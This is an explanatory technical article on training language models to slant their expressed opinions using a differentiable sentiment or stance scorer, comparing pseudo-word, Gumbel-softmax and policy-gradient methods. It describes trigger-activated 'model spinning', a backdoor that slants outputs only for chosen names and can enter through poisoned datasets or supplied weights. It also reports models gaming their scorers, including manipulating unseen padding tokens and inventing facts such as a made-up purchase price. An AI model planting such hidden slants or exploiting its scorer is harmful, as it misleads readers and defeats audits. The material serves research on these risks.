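# Steering a Language Model's Expressed Opinions with a Differentiable Scorer

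## What it means to steer a model's expressed opinion

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a news article and a request for a summary, it writes the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of its choices carry no opinion, but some do, such as whether a minister "explained" or "defended" a policy, which of two facts comes first, and whether to include the opposition's reply. Steering a model's expressed opinion means shifting these choices consistently, so that its text leans towards one side or one tone.

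People can steer a model's expressed opinion with written instructions or by training the model on examples of the text they want. A more direct method uses a scorer, a second model that assigns a text a number or label, such as a rating of how positive it is or the side it takes. The developer then trains the language model to produce text that gets the desired score.

### How training changes the next word

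For every token in its vocabulary (around 50,000 of them in the smaller models that researchers often experiment on) a language model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy case, a model has three candidates for the word after "The committee": "examined" with a logit of 2, "praised" with 1 and "mocked" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the logit of "praised" by one gives "praised" and "examined" a probability of 0.47 each and lowers "mocked" to 0.06. "Praised" is now almost twice as likely as before, but the model can still write either of the other words.

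The logits depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a loss, a function that returns a larger number for a worse output. Language models usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in a reference text. If the reference token is "praised", the loss in the toy case is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if it is the reference token. The gradient is therefore −0.76 for "praised", +0.67 for "examined" and +0.09 for "mocked", so the step pushes the logit for "praised" up and the other two down, with the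 stronger push on "examined".

Developers first run this process on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it from the resulting weights, using a smaller, more specific dataset or a new loss, and requires far less computation.

Cross-entropy is hard to use for training opinions because it needs a reference token at every position. Ordinary summarising can draw on archives of human-written summaries, but there is no archive of glowing summaries about a politician who entered office last month. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) point out in *Spinning Language Models* that generating one automatically would be circular, since a model that can write such summaries is what the developer is trying to build. A scorer avoids this problem because it can judge a summary without a reference. To train the model on that score, though, the developer needs a differentiable objective, meaning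 a function whose gradient can be computed with respect to the model's weights. Picking an actual word makes this impossible, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead gave the scorer "pseudo-words", which are weighted blends of many words.

### Sentiment, stance and what a scorer can measure

Training of this kind raises whatever the scorer measures, so it matters whether the scorer measures sentiment or stance. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text's wording is. Stance is whether the text is for, against or neutral towards a particular target, regardless of wording. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) formally defines sentiment as a function of the text alone and treats stance as undefined without a target. For example, "I am happy" expresses a sentiment but no stance on anything. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, defines stance as how a person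 would answer a proposition.

A text's emotional tone can easily differ from its stance. "The jackals who smeared Senator Ortiz should be ashamed" (an invented example) is furious but defends the senator. "Bravo, Senator Ortiz, a third resignation this year, do keep it up!" sounds cheerful but mocks him. Burnham's examples include "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which expresses both delight and opposition, and "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which declares support without emotion and could come from an enthusiast or a reluctant voter. A text can also imply a stance toward someone it doesn't mention. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of an attack on Mitt Romney whose author probably favours Barack Obama.

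Such cases are common. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, compared human labels for sentiment and stance on two sets of tweets, about 4,000 in one and 6,300 in the other. Among tweets that supported their target, 56% in the first set and 54% in the second were negative in sentiment, since people often defend a cause by attacking what threatens it. However, *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) reports a strong correlation between sentiment and stance in political tweets, although supportive tweets in one of its two datasets were again a mixture of positive and negative. Sentiment therefore seems usable for detecting opposition but poor for detecting support. Training a model against a sentiment scorer to make it support something will make its text more cheerful without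 reliably making it more supportive.

Strongly partisan writing also often scores as neutral in sentiment. In *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran a sentiment classifier over 87,617 messages from sixteen openly partisan channels. It rated about 64% of them neutral, because much partisan writing is presented as news reports. Grief over civilian deaths scores as negative whether the author is mourning Israelis or Palestinians.

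A toxicity classifier is narrower still, measuring only abusive or insulting language. Its score can be a proxy for civility but not for stance, since a polite letter can oppose its target on every point.

Entailment classifiers come closer. They take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predict whether someone reading the premise would infer that the hypothesis is probably true, probably false, or neither. For example, Burnham uses a Trump tweet, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", from which a reader would infer the hypothesis that Trump supports global warming. With hypotheses such as "this text supports the carbon tax", the same classifier can score stance toward any target without new labeled examples. It fails when the text leaves out context the reader needs. "Come and take it" signals support for gun ownership among American conservatives, but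 the words alone don't reveal that. In Burnham's data, human coders disagreed about 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not. The entailment classifier lost more accuracy on the second group than the other kinds of classifier he tried.

The remedy is to fine-tune a scorer on the specific target. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues took a model already trained on tweets, added an output layer with three labels (pro-Israel, pro-Palestine, neutral) and updated all its weights on 736 hand-labelled messages. Its accuracy was 72.1%, eight to eleven points better than keyword matching and an off-the-shelf entailment classifier. General-purpose language models can now classify opinions from instructions alone. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B both reached 0.81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure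 that gives every label equal weight. The texts differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods. All of the methods make many mistakes, which matter more in steering than in a survey of tweets because the gradient leads towards anything that raises the score, including text the scorer misjudges. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summariser to satisfy an entailment scorer with the hypothesis "success", and it summarised an article about an escaped lion as "A success story for a lion".

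### General and targeted slant

A stance is a property of a single text, while a slant is a model's consistent lean towards one sentiment or stance, which shows only across many outputs. Slant can be expressed with a simple count. If S texts support a policy and O oppose it, then (S − O)/(S + O) ranges from −1, when every text that takes a side opposes the policy, to +1, when every such text supports it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* applies this formula to training documents, and it works equally well for outputs.

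A general slant appears across many different inputs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test from autumn 2026 in which the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports OpenAI's statement that fewer than 0.01% of responses show detectable political bias. Both findings can be true, because Convovo counted forced choices between candidates, while OpenAI's figure covers real traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics.

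A targeted slant appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a chosen name, word or subject. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this model spinning. Without the trigger, a spun model performs its main task, such as summarising, as usual, so a check on a random sample of articles may miss the slant. An earlier version of their work, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), contrasts spinning with the older practice of fine-tuning on a one-sided corpus, which slants the model generally and requires that such a corpus exist.

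Conditions that nobody planted can also bring out a lean in a model's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers gave outright voting advice, and tone and sources hardly differed. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, so a sentiment scorer would probably have missed it.

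### Expressed opinions and held ones

"Opinion" here means what a text expresses. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) similarly uses "endorsement" for an output that presents a proposition as true, without assuming the intentions behind a human assertion.

The restriction is sensible because the opinions models express vary so much with the request. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Under neutral prompts, many had a clear default. Grok wrote mostly in favour of the proposition on 50 of the issues. When told to argue for or against, every model mostly complied on at least 97% of the propositions in either direction. Even without such an instruction, a user's politics affect the answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a stated political preference accounted for 12% to 37% of the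 variation in open-weight models' answers, after allowing for other factors, and that no other user attribute accounted for more than 2%. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found GPT 5.4 mini much more one-sided when helping someone write than when giving information or its own view. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed Mistral's answers the most, and interprets this as a sign of "a weakly held political stance".

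Researchers disagree about whether a model holds any stance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot's opinions belong to a character the model is playing, and that the model itself has none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have genuine intentionality. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set aside the philosophical question and asked whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour. They found that it does for highly capable models. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from its answers to some questions about a case, and that number predicted its answers to other questions about the same case well.

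Some experiments examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned models to speak as historical figures, then applied a probe, a small classifier that separates true statements from false ones based on that activity. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the score for the persona's outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, though the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents had a deeper effect in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). It often passed the paper's tests of whether an implanted claim carries over to related tasks, survives challenge and resembles genuine knowledge internally.

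These results concern facts and bear on political opinion only by analogy, because it isn't obvious what a truth probe should output for "taxes are too high". In any case, a scorer's only input is the text, which is also all that a reader of the summary sees.

### Why some tasks allow slant without error

According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, slanting differs from ordinary sabotage only when the task allows several valid outputs for the same input. The scorer must also rate at least one of those outputs as desired.

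Steering a model's expressed opinion requires a task that allows more than one acceptable answer. Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, doesn't qualify, because the only correct tags for "The lion escaped" are determiner, noun, verb. Classifying a review as positive or negative doesn't qualify either. Summarising does, because two competent people will summarise the same article differently. Given an article about an escaped lion, the unslanted model wrote a plain sentence about a three-year-old lion, while the version trained for positive sentiment began "A badass lion has escaped". The positive version scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a human-written summary (48.5 against 47.6).

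ROUGE does not check facts, however. In the earlier paper, one model's ordinary summary described Michelin buying a tyre business "for an undisclosed sum". With the trigger present, the model gave the price as £1.5bn and added that the purchase was meant to raise sales by 20%. At most one of these summaries can be right about the price. When a task has several valid outputs, a model can slant its text honestly, but rewarding positivity does not by itself keep the model to those outputs. The room for honest slanting also varies with the task. Translation allows many wordings but less freedom over content, and when the translator trained for negative sentiment wrote of a "disgraced lion", it added a judgement absent from the matching human-written English summary.

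### Who can steer a model, and what for

The company that builds a model has the most control, since it chooses the data, the loss and the scorers. It may also advertise the result, as when an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

Suppliers can also slant a model's opinions. Few organisations train from scratch; most download weights, buy datasets or rent someone else's training service. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show that a slant can enter through a poisoned dataset or through weights that the victim later fine-tunes. Their 2021 experiments took 22 hours on a single graphics card, although the summariser they used had 140 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

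An operator, who runs a finished model inside a product, can change the model's opinions without any training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. In May 2025, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa "unprompted", as CNBC Africa put it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change that had bypassed its review of prompts. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a few lines of instructions that had been live for 16 hours, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". xAI both built and operated Grok, and the first incident suggests that one employee with access to the system prompt may be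 able to change a model's opinions.

The same techniques have ordinary uses, such as steering a model toward a low toxicity score instead of a high one, or tuning a customer-service assistant for politeness. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's measured probability of toxic output from 0.52 to 0.008 by adjusting its internal activity during generation. They treated sentiment and stance as separate controls.

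A stance scorer can also be used to reduce slant, by setting its target label to "neutral" and training the model towards it. However, Zafeiropoulos and colleagues note that a text without a detectable stance isn't necessarily neutral, and that the partisan channels they studied often conveyed a side by emphasizing certain actors and events. A model that learns to satisfy a neutral label could end up writing in the same flat, report-like way, with its choice of facts still slanted.

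## How a text scorer's gradient reaches the language model

A scorer rates actual words, and picking them blocks the gradient because a slight change in the model's weights usually doesn't change which words are picked. Suppose a model completes "The mayor's plan is" with its most probable word, and gives "new" a probability of 0.5, "brilliant" 0.3 and "costly" 0.2. A small change in one weight might turn these into 0.499, 0.301 and 0.200. The model still writes "new", so the score stays the same. The output changes only when another word becomes more probable than "new", and the score can then jump. The slope of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

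Sampling the word at random doesn't help the gradient reach the language model. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that for any fixed draw of random numbers, the sampled word is still a step function of the weights.

The average score over many completions, however, does change smoothly. If the scorer rates "new" 0, "brilliant" +2 and "costly" −1, the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4. Writing $p_i$ for a word's probability, $s_i$ for its score and $\bar{s}$ for the average, the gradient with respect to the word's logit is

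$$\frac{\partial \bar{s}}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

This gives −0.20 for "new", +0.48 for "brilliant" and −0.28 for "costly". "New" goes down despite its neutral score because that score is below the average. Adding these numbers to the logits changes the probabilities to roughly 0.39, 0.46 and 0.14, which nearly doubles the average score to 0.78.

Developers have to approximate the gradient because computing it exactly takes too many runs of the scorer. Wang and Bui (2026) note in *Beyond ReinMax* that the exact gradient takes one run for every word in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 runs for a single position in a small model such as GPT-2. A scorer also rates whole texts, so the exact gradient for a 60-token summary would require scoring every possible summary, of which there are about 10^282.

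### Pseudo-words

A neural scorer starts by looking up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers (an embedding) for every token in its vocabulary. The lookup amounts to multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced that list with the language model's probabilities:

$$\phi(\theta(x)) = \phi\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\theta(x)) \times W_{emb}\big)$$

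Here $x$ is the input article, $\theta(x)$ are the language model's logits, $W_{emb}$ is the scorer's embedding matrix, and $\phi$ is the scorer, which takes embeddings directly instead of looking them up. In the example, the scorer receives a pseudo-word, which is the sum of 0.5 times the row for "new", 0.3 times the row for "brilliant" and 0.2 times the row for "costly". Each position in the summary gets one pseudo-word, and the rest of the scorer processes them like any other embeddings.

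No step in this chain picks a word, so the whole chain is differentiable. The scorer outputs probabilities for its labels, and a cross-entropy loss compares them with the label the developer wants, such as "positive". The backward pass then computes the loss's gradient with respect to each pseudo-word, then each probability and logit, and finally the language model's weights. The scorer is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change, because training might otherwise lower the loss by making the scorer label everything positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combined this loss with three others, which protect the summaries' quality and confine the slant to articles containing the trigger.

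If a scorer added up a fixed value for each word, the pseudo-word in the example would score exactly 0.4, and its gradient would be the −0.20, +0.48 and −0.28 calculated above. Real scorers are non-linear, so the score of an average text, which the pseudo-word gives, differs from the average of the scores, which the developer wants. Blending each position separately also loses information about which words occur together. A model that writes "very good" half the time and "not bad" the other half has the same word frequencies at each position as one that alternates between "very bad" and "not good". Their blends would be identical, so any scorer would give both models the same score.

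Training can also exploit how the scorer receives its input. Developers pad the shorter texts in a batch with extra tokens, which the ordinary summarising loss ignores. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that if the scorer's loss covers this padding, the model can lower that loss by changing only the padding, which readers never see. They therefore removed padding and other special tokens from the scorer's input. For entailment scorers, they also appended the hypothesis's embeddings to the pseudo-words.

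### Matching the tokenizers

Multiplying by $W_{emb}$ works only if the language model and the scorer number their tokens the same way. Each pre-trained model comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and numbers them, and token 2,000 might be "river" in one model and "ment" in another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mostly avoided this problem by using a summariser and scorers that all share the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a widely used language model for classification.

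For other pairs of language model and scorer, they devised two conversions. One is a matrix that spreads each of the language model's tokens over the matching scorer tokens. If the scorer would split a token into two pieces, each piece gets half the token's weight. Both pieces share one position, so the scorer receives their average instead of the two pieces in sequence. For two vocabularies of 50,000 tokens, the matrix needs about 14GB of graphics memory, more than most of the cards in their experiments had.

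The conversion that takes less compute is a lookup table that keeps only the first piece of each language model token, as split by the scorer's tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", the table keeps only "un". When several of the language model's tokens begin with the same piece, the table keeps only one of those tokens. Scorer tokens with no match become "unknown".

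How much this matters depends on how many tokens the two models share. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, of which 49,407 also exist in RoBERTa's tokenizer. To test the table, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained GPT-2 to write positively, once with a RoBERTa scorer and the table, and once with a scorer built on GPT-2, which needs no conversion. With the trigger present, the share of outputs that the scorer rated positive rose from 48% to 94% with RoBERTa and from 40% to 97% with the matching scorer. The comparison is loose because each model was rated by the scorer used to train it, but the table evidently didn't block the signal. Their German–English translator shared only 40% of its tokens with RoBERTa, and their Russian–English translator shared 33%. They report that the lost content hurt both the translations and the slant.

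*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) takes an even simpler approach, giving every unmatched token an all-zero embedding so that only shared tokens contribute to the gradient. The language model shared 45% of its tokens with one scorer and 55% with another, and the gradient still raised its scores.

### Sampling real words with Gumbel-softmax

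Pseudo-words never commit to a word, but the finished model has to. Gumbel-softmax sampling brings the random choice into training and keeps a gradient. It relies on an old statistical trick. Take a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every word, turn it into $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, which is called Gumbel noise, and add it to the word's logit. The word with the highest total is then a random sample with exactly the softmax probabilities. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which doesn't depend on the weights, but picking the highest total is still a jump. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces that last step with a softmax:

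$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the result comes to a single word. Suppose the noise in the example is 0.1 for "new", 1.2 for "brilliant" and −0.3 for "costly", which makes "brilliant" the winner. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.003, 0.997 and 0.000, so the result is almost entirely "brilliant". At 1 they are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09, and at 10 they are 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, which is nearly an even mixture.

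Lowering the temperature brings back the original problem. Gourevitch and colleagues explain that the formula then behaves more and more like a jump, and that its gradients mostly vanish or become unstable. A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but the scorer then scores mixtures rather than text.

The straight-through estimator avoids giving the scorer mixtures. In code it is one line:

$$y = y_{hard} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde{y}) + \tilde{y}$$

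Here $y_{hard}$ has a 1 for the winning word and 0 for all others, and sg (stop-gradient) makes the software treat its contents as a constant. In the forward pass, when the scorer computes its rating, the two copies of $\tilde{y}$ cancel and the scorer receives the real word "brilliant". In the backward pass, when the software computes gradients, the constants drop out and the gradient passes through the soft weights $\tilde{y}$, as if the text could change smoothly.

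*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls it "clearly a biased estimator". It says the gradient has the right sign for a single layer, but not necessarily through several layers. A language model with a scorer on top has dozens of layers, so the case for using the method there is mostly empirical.

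Results vary by task. Gourevitch and colleagues compared plain straight-through estimation, a version with Gumbel noise, and several refinements, including their own, ReDGE, which replaces the Gumbel noise with a short denoising process. In one test, they used a scorer's gradient to guide a model that solved about 1% of Sudoku puzzles on its own. With ReDGE it solved 89%, and with the strongest alternatives it solved a percentage in the mid-80s, but with plain straight-through it solved far fewer. When they guided an image generator with a scorer that rates how well a picture fits its caption, plain straight-through did as well as ReDGE and better than the Gumbel version.

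*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used Gumbel-softmax to train a language model to write positive continuations of film reviews. In pseudo-word training, a summariser normally predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a reference summary, so one pass gives the logits for every position. In GRADE, the model instead generates up to 64 tokens of its own text, feeding the embedding of each sampled token back in to produce the next. The gradient then has to travel back through the scorer and every generation step. To save memory, Nel kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each position.

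The language model was Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. Nel left these unchanged and trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's existing layers. The scorer was another Qwen3-4B with a new output layer. By design, it had the same tokenizer as the language model, and it classified over 90% of reviews correctly. The data came from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, split into four non-overlapping parts: 5,000 reviews to train the scorer, 10,000 to train the language model, 2,000 to monitor progress and 25,000 for the final test. Each prompt was the opening of a review, cut to at most 32 tokens. A KL penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

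With straight-through estimation, the average reward on the test reviews was 0.763. Without it, when the scorer received the soft mixtures, the average was 0.590 and the gradients sometimes exploded. Nel concludes that the straight-through step is critical. But the mixtures in this experiment were very soft, because the temperature never fell below about 1.8. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 training steps but trained for only 250. At a temperature of 2, the draw in the mayor example gives weights of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the soft version would do at a low temperature.

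### Policy gradients

Policy gradients don't differentiate the scorer at all. The language model writes a complete text $y$ for a prompt $x$, the scorer returns a number $R(x,y)$, and the developer moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average of recent scores. If the text scores above the baseline, every token in it becomes more likely, and if it scores below, less likely. This is REINFORCE, a method from 1992. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a revival of it for language models, where the score can come from a human-preference model, a unit test or a fixed rule as easily as from a neural classifier.

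In the mayor example with a baseline of 0.4, a single sampled word produces one of three updates:

| Word the model happens to write | Chance | Push on "new" | Push on "brilliant" | Push on "costly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "new" | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| "brilliant" | 0.3 | −0.80 | +1.12 | −0.32 |
| "costly" | 0.2 | +0.70 | +0.42 | −1.12 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | −0.20 | +0.48 | −0.28 |

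The estimator is unbiased because the averages equal the exact gradient, but no single draw does. One draw in five pushes "new" up when it should go down, and the push on "brilliant" varies almost tenfold. This variation between draws is the estimator's variance. For the simple additive scorer described earlier, a pseudo-word would give the exact gradient every time.

The baseline reduces the scatter without introducing bias. With a baseline of zero, the averages in the table would be the same, but the standard deviation of the push on "brilliant" would rise from 0.43 to 0.61. A better baseline needs more samples. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) recommend having the model write several texts for the same prompt and using the average score of the others as each text's baseline.

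The longer the text, the harder it is to tell which tokens affected its score. A 64-token review gets one score, which makes all 64 tokens more likely or all of them less likely, including every "the" and "of". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes working out which tokens were responsible for the score as an open research problem. A scorer's gradient gives a separate signal for each position, but that signal is only as accurate as the approximation used to compute it.

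Policy-gradient training may already recover part of the signal that differentiating the scorer would provide. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training carries an approximate gradient of future reward back to earlier tokens, because the backward pass runs through the model's attention layers, which connect each token to those before it. The error in this approximation depends partly on how uncertain the model is about its next token.

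For years the usual policy-gradient method for language models was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). It limits the size of each update and trains a critic, an additional model that predicts the score from an unfinished text, to reduce variance. The critic's errors add some bias. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that for language models the reduction in variance isn't worth the bias. A pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its samples vary far less than those of a model trained from scratch, the setting in which researchers had seen REINFORCE fail. In their experiments, PPO settings with less bias and more variance earned higher rewards, and the limit on update size applied less than 5% of the time. A simple policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons won. Their scorers were models of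 human preference, but the argument depends on the language model and should also hold for sentiment classifiers.

### Bias, variance and memory

The methods differ in what the scorer receives, how accurate the gradient is and how much a developer has to hold in memory:

| Method | Scorer's input in training | Bias | Variance | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Blended embeddings | Yes, unless the scorer is linear | Low, since the scorer's input involves no random word choice | Scorer's internal values for the backward pass; probabilities over the vocabulary at each position |
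| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | Real words | Yes, less at low temperature | Low at high temperature, rising as it falls | The same, plus the chain of generated tokens |
| REINFORCE | Real words | None | High | Only the scorer's output |
| PPO | Real words | Some, from the critic | Lower than REINFORCE | Up to four models: the language model, a reference copy, the critic and the scorer |

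Attempts to remove the bias of straight-through estimation tend to raise the variance. ReinMax, a refinement of the method, is exact for quadratic scorers as well as linear ones. In a small generative model, Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax's gradients, against 2.7 for plain straight-through. They then proposed two variants that reduce the variance but lose some of the accuracy.

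Nel compared GRADE with two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and PPO. GRADE with straight-through estimation reached a test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. Nel presents this as a 50% improvement over PPO and attributes it to steadier gradients. The measured spread of the gradients was 0.003 for this version of GRADE and 0.050 for REINFORCE, with no figure given for PPO. Nel calls these numbers variances in one part of the paper and standard deviations in another. If they are standard deviations, the variances differ by a factor of about 200 or more. Nel also argues theoretically that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary less than REINFORCE's under mild conditions, but GRADE without straight-through estimation had a measured spread of 68, over a thousand times that of REINFORCE.

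GRADE's lead may be smaller than the test scores suggest. On the 2,000 validation reviews, its best score was 0.686 and REINFORCE's was 0.654, a much smaller gap than on the test set. PPO is a weak baseline if Ahmadian and colleagues are right. All the methods ran for 250 steps at the same learning rate, and the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point, was about 10 to 12 for GRADE and near zero for REINFORCE. So REINFORCE had hardly begun to change the model, and a higher learning rate or more steps might have closed the gap. REINFORCE also took about one hour and GRADE about two, so REINFORCE could have run twice as many steps in the same time. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

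The test reward also comes from the scorer used in training, so a model that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would do just as well on the test. Nel reports no separate measure of fluency and no ratings by human readers. GRADE does show that a scorer's gradient can steer a four-billion-parameter model towards positive sentiment within 250 steps on one graphics card, but it is still unclear whether the method beats a well-tuned policy gradient.

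The choice between differentiating the scorer and using a policy gradient often depends on the scorer. Differentiating it requires access to its weights and a compatible tokenizer. A policy gradient needs only the scores, so they can come from a scorer on someone else's server, a panel of human raters or a word count.

### Why scorers misjudge blended words

A scorer is trained only on real tokens, so its training inputs are always rows of the embedding matrix. A blend of "brilliant" and "costly" lies between two rows. The scorer still returns a score with a gradient for that blend, but nothing in its training determined what the score should be.

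Good accuracy on real text doesn't guarantee a good gradient. Gourevitch and colleagues note that two scorers can agree on every real input and still have different gradients between those inputs. Suppose there are only two words, one scoring 0 and the other 1, and let $t$ be the share of the better word in a blend of the two. One scorer might compute $t$ and another $3t^2 - 2t$. Both give 0 at $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$, so they score the real words identically. At $t = 0.2$, however, the first has a slope of +1 and the second a slope of −0.8, so training with the second would push the language model towards the worse word.

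Tejaswi and colleagues address this in diffusion language models, which start with every position masked and fill in a few at a time rather than writing from left to right. Early on, the model is uncertain about nearly every position, so the blends mix many words. The researchers describe two errors. The vocabulary error is the distance between a blend and the nearest real embedding. The larger it is, the further the scorer's input is from anything the scorer saw in training. Straight-through estimation removes this error by giving the scorer a sampled word, but it creates an approximation error, the distance between that word's embedding and the blend through which the gradient flows.

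Their method, entropy-aware reward guidance, mixes the two inputs at each position:

$$e = (1 - w)\,e_{soft} + w\,e_{hard}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

Here $e_{soft}$ is the blend, $e_{hard}$ the embedding of a sampled word, $K$ the vocabulary size and $H(q)$ the entropy of the model's probabilities $q$ at that position. Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability and $\log K$ when all words are equally likely. When entropy is low, the blend is close to a real word's embedding, so the scorer receives mostly the blend. As entropy rises, the sampled word's embedding gets more weight. The gradient flows only through the blend, as in straight-through estimation.

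In practice the weight rarely gets near 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\log K$ is about 10.8, so the three candidates in the mayor example, with an entropy of 1.03, give a weight of only 0.10. The entropies of 4 to 6 that Tejaswi and colleagues observed early in generation correspond to weights of about 0.4 to 0.5. Entropy also doesn't measure how different the candidate words are. If a model assigns probability 0.5 each to "brilliant" and "terrible", the weight is 0.06, and the scorer's input is still almost entirely a blend of the two opposites. That seems a weakness for sentiment and stance, where a single word can reverse the rating.

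Tejaswi and colleagues first used the method during generation, changing the logits but not the weights. They tested it on three collections of prompts, using a scorer of general answer quality to guide Dream, a diffusion model with seven billion weights. At each step they moved the logits up the scorer's gradient three times before filling in more words, and they kept the best of four answers to each prompt. Straight-through estimation scored higher than blends on all three collections when sampling had little randomness, but lower on all three when it had more. The entropy-aware mixture came first in five of the six comparisons and lost the other by 0.04 points. Some of its leads were small, such as 3.07 against 2.95 with a margin of error of about 0.2 on each. The mixture's main advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which of the two simpler methods will work better.

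Three or four gradient steps per round generally improved both the scorer's ratings and those of a separate judge model. Beyond four, the judge's ratings collapsed, although on one collection the scorer's ratings rose until about the fifth step. By then, the gradient was raising the score while making the answers worse. The same can happen with a sentiment scorer, and a developer who checks only the scorer's ratings won't notice.

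The second use does change the model's weights. The model writes answers with the scorer's guidance, and ordinary training then makes it more likely to give those answers without guidance. Tejaswi and colleagues compared this with a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers per prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. After the same number of training steps, the guided approach scored up to 0.90 reward points higher, a relative gain of 70%. It improved faster per hour in only one of four settings, because differentiating the scorer makes each step slower.

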